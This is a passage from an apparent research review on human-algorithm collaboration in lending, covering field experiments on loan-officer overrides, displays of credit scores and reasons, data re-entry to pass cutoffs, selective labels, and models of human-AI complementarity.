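Customers' later payment behavior and credit scores improved more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. The whole advantage came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. For other customers, the two groups of lenders did about equally well.

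One would expect this pattern if the improvement came from information that lenders have and the model lacks. A supplier may learn from a customer's orders or phone calls that the customer's business is growing, and if the customer has no public presence, the model has little other data that would show this growth. When more public information is available, the model may already reflect most of what the supplier knows.

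When several lenders competed for a customer, credit risk got worse with the slider, but future sales orders rose more. Lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. Counting only late payments would make those decisions look like mistakes, even if the extra sales more than covered the losses.

The trial followed loans only until February 2019, so it can't show the effect on losses over a full business cycle. One of its two outcome measures was the platform's own score, which is a weaker test of the lenders' judgment than payment. Costello discloses that she sits on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers may also know more about their customers than a bank officer learns from a single application.

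The trial suggests that showing a number has one advantage that the lending experiment couldn't measure. A lender who sees a recommended limit of 10,000 can raise it to 12,000, but one who sees only "deny" must accept or reverse it. If a lender's private information is useful but modest, a small adjustment may be the right response.

### Showing evaluators the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators saw an algorithm's recommendation as they assessed loan applications. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons, which made four combinations.

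In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. The experiment is therefore evidence about showing reasons. It doesn't show whether instructing loan officers to be skeptical would help, although the interview introduces it as an experiment that encouraged them to evaluate the algorithm critically.

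According to the editors' summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, evaluators working with the algorithm outperformed both evaluators alone and the algorithm alone in all four combinations. Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gain came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, and decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often.

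Showing evaluators the reasons made their disagreements more likely to be right, but not much more frequent. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the reasons seem to have reduced discrimination loss, the loss from overriding the wrong cases, more than they changed overall reliance.

#### Spotting a contradiction

Evaluators were better at finding the algorithm's mistakes when its output appeared inconsistent, a pattern Wang and colleagues call "algorithm self-contradiction". For example, an algorithm might recommend denying a loan while listing a stable income and a clean repayment record as its main reasons. An evaluator could suspect an error without knowing anything else about the applicant.

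That suspicion can count as residual human information, even though it comes from the algorithm's display. An officer with exactly the same data as a model could have such information if the model sometimes uses the data badly.

Wang and colleagues found that differences in how evaluators and algorithms made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better joint results.

Reasons might affect loan officers differently when they accompany a yes/no signal instead of a number. If an applicant scores 51, an officer who sees the score will expect a mixture of good and bad reasons. An officer who sees only "Yes, above 50" might mistake the same mixture for a contradiction and override the signal. One such override would do little harm because the decision is so close, but officers might also learn to ignore contradictions that reveal real errors. Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't test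 reasons with a yes/no signal.

#### Accuracy and fairness

Lu says the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. He considers this fairer because rejection harms borrowers who would have repaid. He gives no figures for either kind of error in the Arizona State University interview.

A lender can wrongly reject fewer applicants overall and still treat groups unequally. Suppose it wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 creditworthy women and 10 of every 100 creditworthy men. If those figures fall to 18 and 5, the gap grows from 10 to 13 percentage points.

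*1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, provides some evidence on gender from a field experiment with a large microloan company in Asia. Evaluators made better approval decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and explanations from the machine. Like *The Power of Disagreement*, this experiment varied information and explanations, and Lu and Zhang are two of that paper's three authors, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

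### What officers add at a small-business lender

*The Value of Man in AI Man* measures loan officers' contribution in money. It studies a lender in Zhejiang, China, that relied on officers alone until 2020, let a model decide from 2021, and brought officers back in mid-2023. The lender hoped officers would help it reach more small businesses, where soft information matters more. A new 24% cap on interest rates had also limited how much it could charge risky borrowers.

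The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or denial, a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the file. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

The researchers compared 24 officers' decisions with the model's recommendations on 18,490 loans the officers approved in 2024. They didn't vary the display, so every officer saw a recommendation with its proposed terms.

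| Average per approved loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

Profit is the present value of what the borrower pays, including money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. For each loan, the researchers subtracted the model's estimated profit from the officer's actual profit and divided by the amount the borrower drew. This difference averaged 0.2% of the amount drawn, and the officer's changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

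The officers' profits were about 9% higher than the model's, but they offered 27% more credit. They made about 8.1 yuan of profit per 100 yuan of credit, compared with 9.5 for the model. The officers therefore seem to have earned more mainly by lending more, and the researchers also identify loan amount as the main source of the difference. If the company had other good borrowers waiting for the money, the officers' contribution could be smaller than it appears.

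#### Profits on loans nobody made

Nobody can observe what would have happened under the model's terms, so the researchers assumed that borrowers would have drawn and repaid amounts in proportion to the smaller or larger credit line, with the same risk of default. For loans the model rejected, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

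In his discussion of *The Value of Man in AI Man*, Miao Liu objects most strongly to the assumption about default. In an invented example of the problem, the model recommends lending 100,000 yuan, but the officer lends 150,000 at the same interest rate. The borrower defaults, and the company loses 30,000. The borrower could have repaid the smaller loan, which would have earned the company 8,000, so the officer's decision cost it 38,000.

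Under the study's method, the smaller loan would also default and lose a proportional 20,000, so the method would record the officer's mistake as costing only 10,000. It understates the damage when an officer causes a default by lending too much.

The researchers note that unpaid principal was rare, partly because the company pursued debts aggressively and China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. When they left out loans in default, the estimated effects kept the same direction, although the evidence for the benefits of soft information weakened. Leaving out defaults doesn't fully answer Liu's objection, because it also removes any loan that the officer's larger credit line pushed into default.

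The results also depend on what is assumed about how much borrowers would have drawn. In a check that assumed they would have borrowed the same amount, up to the model's limit, most of the measured effects shrank, and several of the effects for soft information were no longer statistically significant.

#### Soft information, incentives and fatigue

The researchers used officers' written notes to identify soft information. Officers added more profit when they wrote about support from the borrower's family, explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow, or discussed the prospects of the business. One officer wrote that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. The estimated gains were 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount drawn.

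Agency problems, in which an officer's interests differ from the company's, were associated with larger losses. Officers added about 1.0 point less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, and 0.7 points less when they trailed their colleagues in loan approvals. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, which probably made falling behind more uncomfortable.

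On July 1, 2024, the company began judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. The table, based on the researchers' slides for *The Value of Man in AI Man*, shows how some of the estimates changed. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in officers' added profit when the condition applied.

| Condition | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | 0.20 | 0.79 |
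| Officer and borrower share a hometown | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer decides during peak hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

After the change, soft information such as family support seemed more useful and hometown ties less harmful. But the pressure of falling behind colleagues and deciding during the busiest hours both became more harmful. The researchers treat deciding during those hours as a sign of mental fatigue. Judging officers on quality may have made them work harder on each file and tire sooner. The study compares one half of the year with the other and includes no similar lender without the new policy, so something else could have caused these changes.

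The researchers use loans to borrowers with other debts as a sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it performs better. One officer told them that he and his colleagues judged better than the model. But officers might do worse on these loans because the loans are complicated, without being any more averse to the model. Although most of the estimates were statistically significant, the regressions explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation in officers' added profit, so a lender can't use these factors to predict which individual overrides will add profit.

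Incentives also mattered in a car-lending experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), *Rise of the Machines*, which randomly assigned loans to a human or an algorithmic underwriter. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, though the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. According to *The Value of Man in AI Man*, the human underwriters had an incentive to charge too little to win customers.

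### Re-entering data until the answer is yes

A lender might try to avoid bad overrides by giving officers no discretion. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, studies a lender that based its decisions on hard information, meaning facts an officer can enter in a form. Its officers' pay depended on loan volume. They couldn't overrule the score, but they could change the entries and score the applicant again. Berg and colleagues call each attempt a scoring trial.

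They used a regression-discontinuity design to show that the cutoff itself led to more trials. The method compares applicants whose first scores fall just below and just above the cutoff. These applicants should be nearly identical, so without the cutoff, officers should score them about equally often. Instead, officers ran more trials for the applicants who had just missed it. Officers also changed their behavior when the lender moved the cutoff, which makes it less likely that applicants around the original cutoff were unusual in some other way.

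Berg and colleagues found that extra trials predicted default, which suggests that some officers were choosing their entries to get a pass. Honest corrections could also produce the jump, because an officer has little reason to look for a typing error in an application that has already passed. But if the officers were only correcting errors, the final scores should be more accurate and extra trials shouldn't predict default.

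An invented example shows how re-entering data weakens a yes/no signal. Of 100 applicants who get a yes on the first attempt, 80 repay. An officer then re-enters data for 30 applicants who got a no until they get a yes, and only 15 of them repay. The repayment rate among applicants with a yes falls from 80% to 73%. If the lender gains 25 on each repaid loan and loses 75 on each default, approving everyone with a yes now produces a loss of 250 instead of a profit of 500.

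Showing the number instead wouldn't necessarily prevent this manipulation. An officer who sees a 49 knows that a slightly higher income might be enough for a pass, whereas a bare "no" could mean 49 or 10. Hiding the number could therefore make manipulation harder. The temptation comes from the consequence of falling below the cutoff, so it also exists when a lender shows the full score but refuses everyone below 50.

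Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had no such temptation, because they earned money for correct decisions and couldn't edit the applications. A bank that introduced the study's best-performing signal but paid its officers by volume might not see the same gain in accuracy. Even if officers could approve a loan after a "no" by justifying the decision, they might change an entry instead to avoid having to explain an override.

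The lender could reduce the problem by recording every trial, keeping the first score, and asking for evidence when an officer changes a figure. The number of trials could also be an input to the model, since it predicts default. But officers would probably change their habits if they knew the model counted their trials, and the count might then predict default less well.

### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

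Field studies also have a selective-labels problem, because researchers see repayment only for applicants the lender approved. This affects any judgment about overrides, since researchers can see how a loan turned out when a loan officer approved it against the AI's recommendation, but not whether an applicant would have repaid when the officer rejected one the AI favored.

| | Officer approves | Officer denies |
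|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | Repayment or default visible | Outcome unknown |
| Model recommends denial | Repayment or default visible | Outcome unknown |

Suppose officers refuse 60 applicants whom the model would have approved. The lender gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default. If 54 of the 60 would have repaid, the refusals cost the lender 180. If only 45 would have repaid, the refusals saved it 450. The lender can't tell these cases apart from its records, because they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

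Loans that officers approve against the model's advice can also give a misleading picture of its accuracy. Even if 90% of those borrowers repay, the officers may have picked the few exceptions, and the other applicants the model rejected may be as risky as it predicted.

The data behind *The Value of Man in AI Man* include no rejected applicants. The researchers explain that Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping those applicants' information. They argue that this doesn't distort the average result, because officers rarely rejected anyone the model had approved. Most of the missing applicants were therefore rejected by both the model and the officer, so the officer didn't change the outcome.

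In his discussion of *The Value of Man in AI Man*, Liu accepts this argument for the average but not for the findings on soft information. Officers may approve an applicant mainly when they have heard something encouraging, so the approved loans could make soft information look more valuable than it is. He suggests that the company report what share of model-approved applicants its officers refused. He would consider the problem small if the share were under 5%, but would want stronger caveats if it were 20% to 30%.

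#### Ways around the problem

The slider trial largely avoided the problem because its lenders mostly changed customers' credit limits. Even after a lender cut the limit, the customer usually still owed something, and the researchers could see whether it paid on time. A lender that only approves or denies loans could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, or approve everyone for a short period. Either method shows whether applicants the lender would otherwise have rejected repay their loans, but the lender bears the extra defaults.

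Randomly assigning applicants to officers provides a cheaper but partial answer. Suppose a strict officer approves 70 of every 100 applicants and 65 of them repay, while a lenient officer approves 80 and 71 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the ten extra approvals produced six extra repayments, so applicants on whom the two differ have about a 60% chance of repaying. That is too low for a lender with an 86% cutoff. This method cannot estimate repayment among applicants whom both officers refuse.

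A lender can compare the two formats by randomly assigning applications to officers who see the score or officers who see the yes/no signal, then comparing average profit across all applicants, including those denied. Comparing only the default rates among approved loans would favor whichever format made officers more cautious, even if they were refusing profitable loans.

#### A trial of an AI assistant at a commercial bank

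Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial that could produce some of this evidence, with a planned sample of 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. One hundred officers will work without an AI assistant, and 50 will use each of two versions of the assistant, both trained on the bank's past lending data. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the officer's final decision, so it should be possible to count disagreements and see how officers resolved them.

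The public registration doesn't describe how the two versions differ, so it's unclear whether they show risk in different formats. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans. Neither measures wrongful rejections, although the researchers could combine the two into profit per applicant if they also recorded the profit on each loan.

As of May 2026, the registry listed the trial as ongoing and had no results. Su planned to give officers the assistant from September 2025 to September 2026 and end the trial a year later, leaving some time to see whether the last borrowers repay.

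## Whether people and model together outperform the model alone

The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment got about 74% of their decisions right with the yes/no signal at 50, compared with 68% without the model. The experiment therefore found augmentation but no complementarity, because someone who followed the score every time would have got 82% right.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 106 experimental studies with 370 effect sizes, found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Losses came in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks where people created content. Combinations also tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI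 alone was better. The lending experiment was a decision task with a model that beat the specialists, so a loss was likely on both counts. The 2026 update, which covers generative AI, again found an average loss.

### A test of following a better predictor

The specialists in this experiment had no information that the model lacked, so no display could have helped them outperform the model alone, except by luck. The best possible display would have led them to copy the model every time.

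The 8-point shortfall gives a rough estimate of how often people overrode the model. The model is right in 82 of 100 decisions and the opposite choice is right in 18, so overriding it at random would produce 64 fewer correct decisions per 100 overrides. At that rate, people would have to override the model on about 13% of decisions to fall 8 points short. The true share is probably higher, because people are more likely to override the model on close calls, where an override is less likely to be a mistake.

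The experiment thus measured how well each display got people to follow a better predictor. It can't distinguish a display that helps officers see when to follow the model from one that makes them follow it regardless. Following the model in every case would have outperformed all five formats.

The 82% may also overstate the model's accuracy. If the experiment used about fifty applications, as its published statistics imply, the model's cutoff classified about 41 of them correctly. Its AUC of 0.79 suggests lower accuracy on new applications. If the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width and 66% of applicants repay, a model with that AUC is right about 75% of the time. The specialists judged the same applications, so their accuracy might also change on new ones, and the size of the gap between them and the model is uncertain.

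### What an experiment with private information would need

Dreyfuss and Hoong's further experiments, in which people have private information such as interviews, could test for complementarity if the design allows it.

The private information would have to predict repayment among applicants with the same score. Researchers could meet this requirement by hiding part of the real data from the model. For example, they could retrain the Home Credit model without employment details and give those details to the specialists as interview notes. They could then use the repayment records to measure how much the notes improve predictions beyond the score alone. Attaching invented notes to real applications wouldn't work, because the notes would have no connection with who repaid.

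One group would need to see the notes without the model, because complementarity means that people and model together outperform both people alone and the model alone. The researchers would also need to calculate the accuracy someone could reach by combining the notes and the score correctly. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a display had failed or there was little accuracy to gain.

Some files should contain useful notes and others nothing new, because a display might help with one kind and hurt with the other. If useful notes are rare, the experiment would need far more than fifty applications. Telling only some of the specialists which details the model lacks would also help. Otherwise, when a specialist ignored a useful note, researchers couldn't tell whether the specialist had misjudged it or assumed that the score already included it.

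### When the officer knows about a new job

In this invented example, wrongly approving a loan is as bad as wrongly denying one. A loan officer has 120 applicants, of whom 60 score 40 and 60 score 10. She learns by phone that each has just started a better-paid job, which isn't in the model's data. At any given score, this news triples the odds of repayment. She correctly uses all the information she has.

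| Score | Repay, given the new job | Right decision | Correct if she sees the score | Correct if she sees "No, below 50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 of 60 | Approve | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 of 60 | Deny | 45 | 45 |
| Both | 55 of 120 | – | 85 | 65 |

The new job raises the chance of repayment to 67% for applicants with a score of 40, but only to 25% for those with a score of 10. An officer who sees the scores can approve the first group and deny the second. If she sees only "No, below 50", she can't tell the two groups apart, and she denies them all because only 46% of applicants across both groups repay. The model would have made the same decisions without her, so her phone calls didn't improve them.

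The yes/no signal reduces her correct decisions by 20 out of 120, or about 17 points. In the experiment, where nobody had private information, decisions were about 4 points more accurate with the signal than with the score. If a lender's officers lost 17 points on files containing news like this and gained 4 points on the rest, the lender would do better with the score once about one file in five contained such news. With the experiment's adjusted gain of 2.9 points, the break-even share is about one in seven. Real officers would probably also make mistakes in combining the score with the news, which would raise the break-even share.

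A third category would solve the problem here. If the display separated scores of 30 to 49 from those below 30, the officer would know for which applicants the new job could change the result. The lender could also let her enter the new job and have the model recalculate the score, though officers with a volume target might then keep editing the file until it passed.

### How overlap limits what people can add

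*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes the effect of showing someone a model's output as the value of whatever is new to the person, minus the loss from using it badly. If the loss is larger, the person would have done better without the model.

The main results come from a simplified case in which the person and the model both estimate an unknown number, using independent, equally informative clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. Precision, τ, measures how good a source is and rises with the number of clues behind it. τ₀ is the precision of what is known before either looks at any clues, τ_H is the person's precision, and τ_A is the model's.

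The person knows how precise each source is but makes one mistake, correlation neglect, by treating the model's clues as if they were all new. The average squared errors are then

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

model alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with model: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap. The table shows what happens as the model improves when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 60%.

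| Model's precision | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 |

Advice from the weakest model makes the person's estimates slightly worse, because the person double-counts information they share with the model, and this outweighs the little new information the model adds. When the model is as accurate as the person, the two together outperform either alone (complementarity). When the model is more accurate than the person, its advice improves the person's estimates, but the model alone is more accurate than the two together.

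If the overlap is below one half, even a weak model helps. Complementarity is impossible if the overlap exceeds

½ + τ_H / [2(τ₀ + τ_H)],

which is 75% with these numbers. The paper concludes that the model alone eventually wins as models improve, if people go on making the same mistake.

Because λ measures overlap as a share of the model's clues, a loan officer can have nothing to add even when λ is low. Suppose the model has four times as many clues as the officer, including all of hers. The overlap is only 25%, and with τ₀ and τ_H still at 1, using the model reduces her error from 0.50 to 0.22, while the model's error alone is 0.20. The lending experiment showed the same pattern of augmentation without complementarity. A lender looking for complementarity should therefore ask how much of the officer's information the model lacks.

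The formulas assume normally distributed errors and a numerical estimate, whereas a loan officer approves or denies. They also leave out automation neglect, the tendency to give a model too little weight, although the specialists showed it. The exact cutoffs are therefore unlikely to apply to a loan office. The analysis also doesn't compare display formats.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

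The officer in that framework knows how precise the model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study what she can safely do when she doesn't know the model's precision. They use "complementarity" to mean doing better than the person alone, which is called "augmentation" in this report.

In the main analysis, the loan officer knows how good her own estimates are and can compare them with the model's predictions. She knows only a range of possibilities for how closely those predictions follow the truth. She wants a way of using the model that does at least as well on average as ignoring it under every possibility, and better under at least one.

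Such a rule exists if the model's predictions follow the truth to at least some minimum degree and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If she is too optimistic about an applicant, for example, the model shouldn't tend to be too optimistic as well. When errors do go together, a safe rule for numerical estimates exists only if

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her estimates that is noise).

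Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's predictions and the truth. Suppose δ is 0.5. If noise makes up 64% of the variation in her estimates, γ must be below 0.32. A better judge can accept less shared error. If noise makes up only 19% of the variation, γ must be below about 0.1.

If she knew the model's quality exactly, any useful new information in its predictions would be enough. Uncertainty about that quality makes the requirement much stricter. Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes/no decisions, with a rule that overturns the person's choice only when even a pessimistic reading of the model supports it. If errors are normally distributed, the same condition on errors makes that rule safe.

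Their data suggest that the condition often fails. They compared people's predictions with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI language models from 2025. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Various prompts reduced the correlation, but only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, made it negative. Even then, combining the two predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

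Officers and credit models probably share errors too, because both overrate a borrower with a strong application who later falls ill. But unlike Byun and Wilder's decision-maker, lenders can usually check past scores against repayment. Their result matters most when those records predict repayment poorly, such as after a recession begins or when a lender enters a new market.

### Signals chosen to add something

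If people gain mainly from information they don't already have, a system could search for that information. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read the text available to a decision-maker and an existing recommendation, then pick out the findings that the recommendation does not reflect.

The researchers had a language model list the findings in a set of past cases, then estimated how each finding changes the chance of an outcome, given the recommendation. For each case, they selected the smallest set of findings that would most improve the decision. They then trained the model to produce such sets and gave it no reward for a finding that wasn't in the text. For a lender, the text might be interview notes and the recommendation a credit score. The system would leave out a low income that the score already reflects but might highlight a relative's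 promise to help with payments.

The test with people was a content moderation task in which 232 online participants judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a yes/no recommendation based on the views of one demographic group, and the correct answer was the majority view of a much broader set of raters. Each participant judged seven conversations under each of four conditions.

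| Help in addition to the recommendation | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings that predict the answer, chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Findings chosen to add to the recommendation | 60.9% |
| A second model's direct prediction | 48.2% |

The complementary findings raised accuracy by about 11 points, and the 95% interval for that condition (56.7% to 65.1%) doesn't overlap with the intervals for the other conditions. The direct prediction didn't help, although in theory it contained the most useful information. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may need such information in a form they can interpret.

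This is promising for lenders that use yes/no signals, since the recommendation in the test was also a yes or no. But participants without extra help did no better than chance, so they had more room to improve than experienced loan staff might. The "correct" answer was also a majority opinion, which differs from whether a borrower repays. Finally, the method drops findings that occur too rarely to measure well, and these may include a loan officer's most valuable information, such as a call from an employer that is about to close.

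Complementary findings also don't solve the problem with the applicant's new job. A system could point out that the score doesn't include the job, but an officer who sees only "No" still wouldn't know whether the job should change her decision.

### Keeping a person in the decision anyway

A lender may want an officer to decide even if the model alone would be more accurate. Dreyfuss and Hoong point to legal risk. A lender that leaves decisions to an opaque model may find them hard to explain, defend or audit when a regulator or rejected applicant challenges them.

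Loan officers may also have goals other than maximizing profit. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximizing recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers. Those overrides look like mistakes if only profit is measured, but a lender might want them, and the law might require a decision different from the AI's.

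People can also notice that conditions have changed. A model trained on past loans may keep approving loans to workers at a factory that has just announced layoffs, and it will make the same mistake on every such application. The lender's records won't show the problem until borrowers start missing payments. An officer who reads the local news could act sooner.

But having a person decide doesn't guarantee any of these benefits, and it makes decisions less accurate. Going by the experiment's figures, specialists with the best signal would make about 80 more mistakes per 1,000 applications than the model alone. Some of those mistakes would be refusing people who would have repaid. Two applicants with identical files could also get different decisions because different officers handled them.

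If an officer copies the model's "no" and makes up reasons afterwards, the lender's records misstate why the loan was denied. Chan's participants also avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment, though they still wanted the predictions. They avoided explanations less when these were presented as purely financial or left out demographics. A bank that pays its officers for repayment therefore can't count on them to look for discrimination. It can test for unequal treatment more reliably by comparing the model's recommendations across thousands of applicants than by relying on an officer to notice it in one file.

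A lender could also let the model decide the clear cases and leave officers the close ones, which score near the lender's cutoff. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found for fact-checking divided the work this way. Unfounded overrides do the least harm in close cases, and information from a phone call is most likely to change which decision is right there.

For decisions that don't legally need a person's final say, Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest having the officer supply information and the model combine it with everything else. The officer would record the new job but wouldn't have to decide how much it should count. This would work well for facts common enough for the lender to learn how they relate to repayment. A borrower's evasive answer about a lawsuit is harder to record and may never recur in the same form, so the lender would still need the officer's judgment of what it means.
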